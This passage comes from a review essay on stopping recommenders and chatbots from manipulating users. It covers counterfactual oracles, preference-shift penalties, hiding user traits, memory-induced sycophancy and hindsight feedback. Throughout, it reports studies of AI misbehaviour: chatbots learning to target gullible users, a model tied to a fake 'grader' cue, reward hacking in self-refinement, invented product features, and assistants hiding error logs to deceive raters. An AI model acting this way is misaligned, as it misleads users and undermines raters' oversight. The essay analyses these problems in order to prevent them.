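Nobody has a general way to prove that people's opinions are stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But Gauthier and colleagues measured a shift in views among X users, which gives some reason for doubt. If the shift was a side effect of favouring popular posts, a path-specific objective would not necessarily have prevented it.

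### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Another way to keep influence out of the reward is to score a system only when its output had no influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this for an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. Rewarding an oracle for accurate forecasts gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. It might also use its answers to manipulate its readers.

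In their design, the developers occasionally erase an answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the erased answer. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where *o* is the forecast, *F* is the true outcome, *S* is a score that is highest on average for an honest forecast, and I_E is 1 if the developers erased the answer and 0 if they didn't. A standard choice for *S* is the squared error with a minus sign. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

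Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned a fixed profit if the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the oracle's forecast if people saw it. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, but after publication the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle's published forecasts were therefore wrong, even though its error on erased ones fell to zero.

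An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would get a better accuracy score. It could forecast 10.5 for the same company, and the company would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate because publishing it had raised the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle is designed to forgo this kind of accuracy.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy in which nobody reads the answer, which removes the incentive to influence the real world. A discussion post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in more familiar terms, with an erasure selecting one episode for the system to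 learn from.

A recommender can't use this design unchanged, because users can only click on posts they are shown. The nearest equivalent would be to give a random group of users a chronological feed and train the model only on their clicks. The model could then rank posts for everyone else without training on any clicks that resulted from its own ranking. The group would have to stay on the chronological feed, because the clicks of anyone who had used the ranked feed would reflect its influence.

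Armstrong and O'Rourke's warnings also apply here. The oracle learns only from erasures, but these must be rare for it to be useful. If developers erase one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions for each training example. They also must not ask a second oracle an erased question and read its answer, because the first oracle would then be forecasting a world influenced by the second. Users on a plain feed pose the same problem if they also use a competitor's ranked feed.

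*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Developers don't have to hide any real answers, but the result depends on how well the planning model represents a world without readers. This is much the same difficulty as forecasting the delicate state.

### Predicting and penalising shifts in preference

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a less strict approach, which keeps actual engagement in the reward but adds terms that penalize some changes in users. It also proposes a way to predict those changes before a company releases a new recommender.

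The prediction starts from records of which items users saw and which they chose. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences. A fixed formula turns these into probabilities for the next choice, on the assumption that people are more likely to choose items that fit their preferences. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items for the modelled user. They then simulate the user's choice, add it to the history and estimate the preferences again. They repeat this many times to predict how the new recommender would change people's preferences.

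Somebody then has to say which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They name two "safe shifts" and treat departures from them as suspect. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, the score for each chosen item is the sum of three values:

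value to the user as they are now + value to the user as they were at the start + value to the user as they would have become with random recommendations

An item that pleases only the changed user scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The users started out with similar tastes and gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The table shows the average total value of the items chosen over an episode, for recommenders trained directly on these users.

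| Whose preferences judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it shifted users' tastes toward content that had slightly negative value by their earlier preferences. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. This is further evidence that a short horizon reduces such changes without eliminating them.

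The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. This was only 8% below the ordinary myopic system, and the recommender served users' original tastes about three times as well. A company that already uses myopic ranking might find that loss acceptable. With the penalty, the myopic recommender improved on every measure, including engagement, but this result is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of such systems as somewhat arbitrary because they optimise the combined score only one step at a time.

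The penalised recommenders trained on the exact sum in the last row, so their high totals show that the training worked but are not evidence that the sum measures manipulation.

A company would have to rely on predicted users. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on predicted users and then tested them on the true ones. The penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. But the unpenalised recommender's sum was 7.17 on the predicted users, more than twice the true figure. The predictions ranked the two recommenders correctly but badly underestimated how far the worse one departed from the safe shifts. A company could use such predictions to choose between recommenders, but not to decide whether one is safe enough to release.

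The penalty also reduces the incentive to change users without removing it. In the two-post example with equal weights, if random recommendations leave the chance of an evening click at 45%, the calm post wins with 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.75 = 2.15, against 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.70 = 2.10 for the angry post. But if the angry post raised the chance of an evening click to 60%, it would win by 2.25 to 2.20. A path-specific objective would still choose the calm post, no matter how strong the effect.

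Users' "initial" preferences are a problem on any service that has been running for years, because the previous recommender has already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues propose working backwards from a user's history to estimate their preferences when they joined. That estimate relies on the same assumption about how preferences produce choices, and real choices also depend on moods and beliefs that their simulation leaves out. If the assumption is wrong, the method predicts people's choices less accurately, which provides some warning.

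### Legitimate changes of mind

People change for good reasons too. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who independently becomes interested in politics and clicks on every political article that appears. A recommender rewarded by an old model of that user would keep showing very few political articles. Updating the model would help, but the developer would then have to separate the changes the recommender caused from those it didn't. Kasirzadeh and Evans say this requires a better understanding of how preferences change on their own.

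The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues shows that a frozen model of a user's preferences can become outdated and also reward a system for keeping the user from changing. In their example, Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a system that learned Bob's preferences while he believed the conspiracy theories would try to win him back if he stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Updating the model might not end it, because a locked-in user may confirm that they like things as they are.

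Rewarding an assistant for satisfying a user's original preferences can even push the user away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one after he wanted to stop. Everitt and colleagues' diagram is still correct, because the assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

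Using the preferences people would have developed without the system avoids some of this lock-in, and both 2022 methods allow it. But this gives no credit for helping someone improve on what would have happened anyway, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues therefore also considered a rule that permits influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies this rule is doing nothing.

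Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that rule to recommend inaction in many real situations, and they reject the goal of leaving preferences alone. They see influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they think developers should set limits on it. One limit is that the person at the end of the process should not wish it had gone some other readily available way. This would allow a tutor to change a pupil, but on its own it would also allow a system to turn Bob into a contented believer, because the Bob who judges the process is the one the system produced. Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with others, including one on conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values, but they have not tested their framework on users.

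Developers could preserve more of the reward for helpful changes by choosing carefully what to treat as delicate. A maths tutor could earn credit for changing what a pupil knows and none for changing how much the pupil likes the tutor. This separation is harder in therapy. A good therapist tries to weaken a gambler's wish to gamble, while Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage it. If the reward ignores changes in that wish, the chatbot gets no credit for weakening it or for encouraging it.

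## Hiding the user's traits and live reactions when the model answers

Path-specific rewards and preference penalties both depend on a forecast of what users would have been like without the system. A developer can avoid needing this forecast by leaving the reward unchanged and restricting the policy's input, for example by switching off a chatbot's memory or ranking posts without the person's history. This can't prevent manipulation that works on everybody, but it can prevent targeting, because a policy can treat gameable users differently only if its input distinguishes them from other users.

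### How strong a cue has to be

Suppose again that a harmful reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, while a decent reply earns 0. If the input implies a probability *p* that this user is gameable, the harmful reply earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only if *p* is above one half. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49. A cue multiplies the odds by how many times more common it is among gameable users than among the rest, so a single cue has to be more than 49 times as common among them before targeting pays. A profile stating that the user believes whatever the chatbot tells them might be that informative. One anxious sentence probably isn't.

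Weak cues add up, however. Two independent cues, each eight times as common among gameable users, multiply the odds by 64 and raise *p* to about 57%. The threshold also falls if dissatisfied users tend to leave without rating anything. If the harmful reply lowers reward by only 0.1 on average with ordinary users, it raises expected reward once *p* exceeds about 9%, and a single cue five times as common among gameable users is enough to reach that level. Hiding a profile can therefore help even if some cues remain, as long as they are weak and gameable users are rare.

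### Annotators the model knows nothing about

When developers train a model on annotators' judgements, the prompt normally contains nothing about the person who will compare the responses, so the model can't use a manipulative tactic only on the few annotators it would work on. Williams and colleagues note, however, that in some projects, including the one that produced an early Anthropic dataset, annotators chat with the model themselves, and their messages reveal something about them.

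A model trained on anonymous ratings can still learn whatever pleases most annotators. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined whether people generally prefer validating responses, using three large collections of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement, but it depended a lot on who rated the responses and what they were asked to judge. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it ranged from +23.4 points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, to −2.3 among annotators recruited across five countries.

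Hiding the user's traits gives no protection if the prompt reveals who the rater is. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mainly studies models trained to follow a written constitution, but one additional experiment used the open model gpt-oss-20b without that training. The model was rewarded for answering harmful requests only when the user began by claiming to be one of its graders. Midway through training, it also answered up to a third of the requests without the claim. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of test requests with the claim and fewer than 1% of those without it. In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's written reasoning included the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply.

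This was a single training run, and the researchers deliberately made the reward depend on the claim. It shows how closely training can tie bad behaviour to a cue about the rater, but not that ordinary feedback would do the same.

### Targeting without the label "gullible"

Williams and colleagues were concerned that the word "gullible" in a profile made it too obvious to their simulated therapist which users were gameable. They trained further versions with other cues, on a population in which half of the users were gameable. In one version, the two groups' profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. For example, a gameable user might wear a red armband to matches, while another user might keep a blue stress ball at work. In another version, the therapist received no profile, but the users' opening messages differed in tone. Gameable users tended to look for permission, while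 the others tended to express regret or a wish to change.

In both of these versions, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than when they were described as "gullible". Williams and colleagues suggest that a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible, and so produces fewer of the harmful replies that training could reward.

The colour experiment suggests that deleting only the sensitive fields of a profile isn't enough. Any cue that predicts feedback is useful to the policy, whatever it means to a human reader, and a developer can't list all such cues in advance.

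Even when both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. But half of the users were gameable, so even a slight cue raised *p* above one half. If the chatbot were equally accurate in a population with 2% gameable users, only about 7% of the users it behaved harmfully toward would be gameable, and with rewards of +1 and −1, harmful replies would lose far more reward than they gained. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of gameable users, though they did not vary it in this version.

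Real conversations also contain many cues about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks for their usual questions, from coursework to recipes. The researchers then asked two models to guess each student's political views from the conversation. The students rated Claude Sonnet 4's guesses as somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. Deleting a stored profile would not have removed this information from the conversation.

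No published experiment appears to have trained the same chatbot on user feedback with and without access to users' traits and live reactions, then compared how often it manipulated users. Williams and colleagues' variants come closest, but in every variant the chatbot could still tell users apart in some way.

### Sycophancy with and without a profile

Researchers have more often varied the information they give a model after training. These tests measure how existing models respond to information about a user, which may differ from what the models would learn from further training on that user's reactions.

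Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users, each containing a claim that the model should not simply accept. They counted how often the models failed to challenge claims that needed correcting, and repeated the test with different material before the message. The long conversations in the table contained about 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

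| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of this user | +6.97 |
| This user's profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and coding | +2.42 |
| This user's profile, then a long conversation with this user | +3.53 |
| Long conversation with this or another user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science, maths and coding, no profile | −1.45 |
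| Profile of a different user | Little change |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A mismatched profile had only a small effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the profile's content and not merely to its presence. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this more directly by reversing the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side.

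The message itself affected inappropriate agreement almost three times as much as the profile did. With no added material, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message suggested that the user was closed to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when it suggested that the user welcomed disagreement. Deleting the profile does not remove this 20-point gap.

Jain and colleagues tested five models with their students' real conversation histories. They asked for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time without any history. Adding the student's conversations raised the rate by 12 percentage points, and a short memory profile distilled from those conversations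 raised it by 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, which started at 36%, the increases were 2 and 33 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that part of the profile's effect may have come from the accompanying instruction to personalise. Unrelated synthetic conversations also made some models more agreeable, by 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, but unrelated material slightly reduced agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. Removing personal facts would not remove effects caused by long context or by the instruction.

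### What memory systems leave out

A memory system extracts short notes from old conversations and inserts the relevant ones into new prompts. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial memory systems with giving the model the whole earlier conversation. Language models wrote these conversations, in which a user argued for a mistaken view. The researchers later asked the model questions for which that view implied the wrong answer. They measured how often the model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

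On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time with the full conversation, and 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of the time with notes from the three systems. Asking it the same questions again without context produced a rate of 1.0%. On science and medical questions, the rate stayed below 4% throughout.

Mem0, the system with the worst result, added the least text, about 47 tokens per question. Bensal and colleagues trace the problem to notes that keep the user's opinion and discard the assistant's objections. Mem0's rate on moral questions was 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction in the earlier conversation, and 42.1% if the user had resisted it. A developer who replaces full histories with brief profiles to protect privacy could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic while giving it less information. Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarising the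 whole exchange, reduced the problem without making the system worse at recalling facts.

Switching memory off would also discard useful information. When the user in the earlier conversation had been right, notes from the memory systems led models to correct their answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong.

A milder restriction can also worsen performance on some tasks. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested an instruction to use memory only when appropriate. With full dialogues as memory, the instruction improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's performance by 31.6% on tasks where memory conflicted with the evidence. On tasks that called for personal memory, performance fell by 13% to 21%, depending on the memory set-up. Averaged over all tasks, the instruction helped when the model had full dialogues and slightly hurt performance with each of the three memory systems.

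### Reactions that a model sees while it works

A model that sees reactions and then tries again can exploit them without any training, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. Hiding the reactions from the model prevents this, but leaving them out of the training reward does not, because this kind of exploitation doesn't involve changing the model's parameters.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 score and comment on a college application essay and another copy revise it, for five rounds. Human readers scored every version using the same criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. A copy of the scoring model that had not seen the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using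 a model to score the essays.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each copy saw. The gap between the model's scores and the human scores was clear when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider at three rounds than at one. When the copies saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so showing one copy more rounds than the other could reduce the problem. The study covered 23 original essays and did not include a version in which the writer saw no scores. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect than GPT-3.5, but *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent models still do something similar in programming when they change their code to satisfy faulty tests.

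A study by Alexander Pan and others, summarised by Pan, He and colleagues, offers a closer parallel to social media. A language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. A company that used a model to run an account this way could hide the likes and replies from it between posts. The model would have no engagement figures to work towards, but it also wouldn't find out when readers had misunderstood a post or pointed out an error.

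A chatbot's developer can hide star ratings, emoji and viewing times from the model, but can't hide every reaction, because the user's next message is often both a reaction and the next request. For example, the model has to see "No, that's not what I meant" in order to respond to it.

### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act gives users of large platforms in the European Union the right to keep their traits out of a ranking. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate such things as a person's interests or behaviour.

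A chronological feed of the accounts someone follows is the familiar example. The wording of Article 38 also seems to allow a feed of the posts with the most likes overall. Such a feed can't single out a person who is vulnerable to manipulation, but it still favours whatever provokes the most people. If the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X came from favouring popular posts, this kind of feed could produce it too. Article 38 does not itself require platforms to publish how many people choose the option, and public figures on its use are scarce.

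The largest measured loss from removing personal data comes from online shopping. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and colleagues describe a field experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. They removed all personal data from the recommendation algorithm for half of the customers, and purchases fell by 81%, according to Harvard Business Review (2024). CKGSB, the business school where Sun teaches, explains that the change applied to recommendations on the homepage, so the 81% probably refers to purchases made through those recommendations and not to everything the customers bought.

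Large, well-known sellers were barely affected. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* reports that smaller niche merchants lost the most, and that browsing and purchases fell most among newer customers, women, and people from smaller cities and towns. Newer customers have probably had less time to learn where to look without recommendations.

The figure is a poor guide to what users would lose. People presumably needed some of the things they didn't buy and would have regretted buying others. A shop designed from the start to work without personal data might also lose less than one that suddenly removes it.

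Experiments with chronological feeds found similar drawbacks. In the 2020 election study on Facebook and Instagram, people with a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Gauthier and colleagues similarly found that engagement rose when people on X switched to the algorithmic feed. These experiments replaced the whole ranking method, so they can't isolate the effect of hiding personal data.

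### Losing the signs of distress

Cues that help a chatbot exploit someone can also help it protect them. Suppose a user tells a chatbot in March about a gambling debt and asks in April how to raise a credit card limit quickly. A chatbot that remembers the debt could ask what the money is for, whereas one without memory would treat the request as an ordinary banking question.

Williams and colleagues' explanation for why the model learned more slowly with the word "gullible" fits this concern. If they are right, the original model was more careful when it saw signs of vulnerability, and training on user feedback reversed this. Hiding those signs from a model without such training would then remove a protection.

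Hiding the user's traits can also make harm harder to measure. In the milder therapy variants, such as overeating and overspending, the model that judged the replies counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible. Williams and colleagues estimate that, without this information, the measured rate of harm could not exceed about 85% even if every reply was harmful.

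A developer could therefore show the profile to a separate monitor while hiding it from the chatbot that learns from user reactions. The monitor would have to be trained on something other than those reactions, or it would face the same pressure. It would also have to block or replace harmful replies itself, because a warning in the chatbot's prompt would reveal which users are vulnerable.

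## Collecting the rating after the outcome is known

A chatbot doesn't need any information about a user to make a false claim that pleases everyone, so hiding users' traits from it doesn't prevent such claims. Hindsight feedback can help if users discover that a claim was false before they rate the chat.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the cheapest model doesn't give its resolution. About 30% of similar models have 8K. A television with 8K is worth +1 to the shopper, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the shopper expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying the television and doesn't buy it. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the shopper expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys it.

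If shoppers rate the chat by what they expect to get from it, the false claim scores 0.8 at the end of the chat and honesty scores 0. After delivery, the false claim scores −0.4 on average and honesty scores 0. The early rating accurately reflects how the shopper feels, but that feeling depends on a forecast based on evidence the chatbot supplied.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this difference into symbols. Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends, *z* the user's state of mind at that point, including their beliefs, and θ their preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the total benefit the user can then expect from what they go on to do, with later benefits discounted. The foresight value is

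E[EU(s, z; θ)], where *s* follows b(s | z),

and b(s | z) is what the user believes about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value is

E[EU(s, z; θ)], where *s* follows P(s | w),

and P is the forecast of a "world model", a separate system that predicts outcomes from its own information, *w*.

The formulas differ only in the source of *s*. Both include the user's state of mind because it determines what the user does next. In the example, the false claim still leads the shopper to buy the television, but it no longer makes the television look better when the developer computes the reward.

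A developer could get hindsight feedback by waiting for real outcomes. Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes instead, because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice is impractical and ethically difficult. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, the world model generates the outcome, and an evaluator rates the conversation after seeing it.

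The method works only if the world model's information is independent of what the chatbot told the user. If the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. If the prompt included the chatbot's false claim about 8K, the world model might describe the delivery of an 8K television, and the claim would again earn a high rating.

If the condition holds, even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead users about the outcome, because nothing the chatbot says can change the world model's errors. But the chatbot can still learn to give bad advice from those errors. For example, a world model that overrated a useless food supplement would reward the chatbot for recommending it.

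Liang and colleagues also prove that evaluators compare policies more accurately when they see further ahead. If they see *N* steps, the error in the estimated difference between two policies is at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. At γ = 0.9, each extra step lowers this limit by 10%, and 22 extra steps cut it to about a tenth of its original value.

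### Training on shopping, restaurant and course advice

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advised simulated customers about products, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot received a table of three options, with the price and eight features of each. The customer couldn't see the features and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some customers also preferred the cheapest suitable option.

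The researchers scored each decision without using the customer's rating. This "true utility" was 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that failed the requirement. For a suitable option, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customers and the evaluators and served as the world model. As evaluator, it picked the conversation with the better service from each pair, and the researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 such comparisons per setting. With immediate feedback, the evaluator's input was only the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the input also included whether the chosen option met the requirement.

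The table shows the results for the shopping chatbot Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. True utility averaged −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tests, which used Llama-3-8B, and hindsight raised true utility in both. Immediate feedback did somewhat less damage when the chatbot learned directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, but true utility was still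 −0.51.

The chatbots trained on immediate feedback invented or exaggerated good features and left out bad ones. One told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its table did not specify the resolution, and the customer bought it. The version trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, which did have 8K. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that training on human feedback made models significantly more likely to make statements without regard for their truth, in tests that included a marketplace dataset.

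Even with hindsight, the chatbot was not a very good adviser. Its true utility was 0.18, well below the 1 that a customer scores for buying the cheapest suitable product. The smaller world model was less accurate than the larger one but did nearly as well, as expected from the independence condition.

Training only on shopping also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. In a sycophancy test, the share of answers that changed with the user's stated preference was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after immediate feedback and 66.7% after hindsight feedback, so hindsight feedback produced a much smaller improvement on this test.

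### A study with 200 shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tried two versions of the shopping chatbot, both based on Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. For each of ten shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned ten people to each version. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

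| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their ratings at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference. Those ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not for the one trained on immediate feedback, so the ratings were more informative when the chatbot was more truthful.

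The study comes close to a fair test of when to collect feedback. The two chatbots differed only in the feedback used to train them, participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, and true utility did not depend on what participants thought of the service. However, the chatbots were trained on simulated ratings and then tested on people. In a separate check with ten scenarios, the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority of 30 people every time about which of two shops served them better, and 95% of its actions matched theirs. That supports using the simulation for shopping, but it is little evidence of how well the simulation would imitate someone rating advice about a marriage.

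The task was also short and unusually easy to check. Participants typically finished in about five minutes, read prewritten replies and bought nothing with their own money. They gave the "later" rating shortly after the first, once a message had told them a simple fact about the product. The study shows the value of knowing the outcome, but not how well people can judge advice months later, when they have partly forgotten it and much else has happened.

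*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) collected ratings from people who used a language model in everyday life and later asked them to reflect on its answers. Participants often revised their first ratings after acting on an answer, especially for accuracy and relevance. This makes it less likely that the gap is limited to invented shopping tasks. But neither study trained a chatbot on ratings from people who had lived with the results of its advice.

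### Outcomes that the rater never sees

Hindsight removes the reward for a false claim only if the rater learns that the claim was false. In one of Liang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred a low price. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another for $770 also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, and because its racks were adjustable, the partial hindsight used in training would not have revealed that the claim was false. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

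People who buy nothing may never learn what they missed, and in the study they received no further information. Delaying the rating therefore gives little protection against a chatbot that talks someone out of a good choice, as the booking chatbot did to hide its errors.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what a system has done. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose the rater would give −2 to a visible failure, −3 to a failure the assistant had hidden, and 0 if the assistant had never tried. An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks a hidden failure has probability *q*, the empty log earns −3*q* on average. This is better than −2 whenever *q* is below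 two thirds, so the assistant learns to hide its errors unless the rater is quite suspicious.

A suspicious rater can cause a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation prints no message by default, so a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long log to prove that it did the work, though the rater would rather not read it. They call this "overjustification", meaning that the system gives up some real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They use "deceptive inflation" for raising the rating by making the rater overestimate the system.

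They prove that, under some conditions, training on partial observations leads to at least one of these problems whenever it picks the wrong policy. Suppose one policy looks best to the rater when a different policy is actually best. If events fully determine what the rater sees, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the policy that is best.

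*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes the gap as an evaluation error, Δ = J_obs − J, where J_obs is the average return as it appears from the rater's partial view and J is the true average return. Because J_obs = J + Δ, training can raise J_obs by improving the work or by increasing the rater's error.

Withholding information about a user's weaknesses from the model prevents it from targeting them. Restricting what the rater sees can have the opposite effect, because raters can't penalise errors they know nothing about. A developer who shortens transcripts to save annotators' time, or removes details to protect privacy, may therefore make deception more rewarding.

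A developer who can't show the rater everything can try to correct for what the rater believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that appeared to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. A positive rating then shows that the rater wants the robot to hold the ball, so the developer should count it in favor of holding the ball, not of the position that created the illusion. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulated cases. It led to the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the right answer.

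The correction requires the developer to know each rater's beliefs, which is hard outside a toy example. It also can't distinguish between two outcomes that always look the same to the rater, however many ratings the developer collects. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on everything the system did.

### Ratings from a person the advice has changed

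The hindsight formula keeps θ, the user's preferences, fixed. This is reasonable when someone is buying a television, since a shopper who needed 8K before the purchase still needs it afterwards. But advice about diet, politics or relationships can change what a person wants, as when Alice's assistant made her content with an unhealthy diet.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues analyse "final reward", an objective that scores all of a system's actions by the person's final preferences. The argument for it is that people usually understand their own wants better in retrospect. But they call it a "carte blanche for influence incentives", because it ignores what the person wanted before the influence.

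If Bob rates the first conspiracy theory after it has converted him, he gives it +100 instead of −100. Converting him then produces a net gain after one post instead of three.

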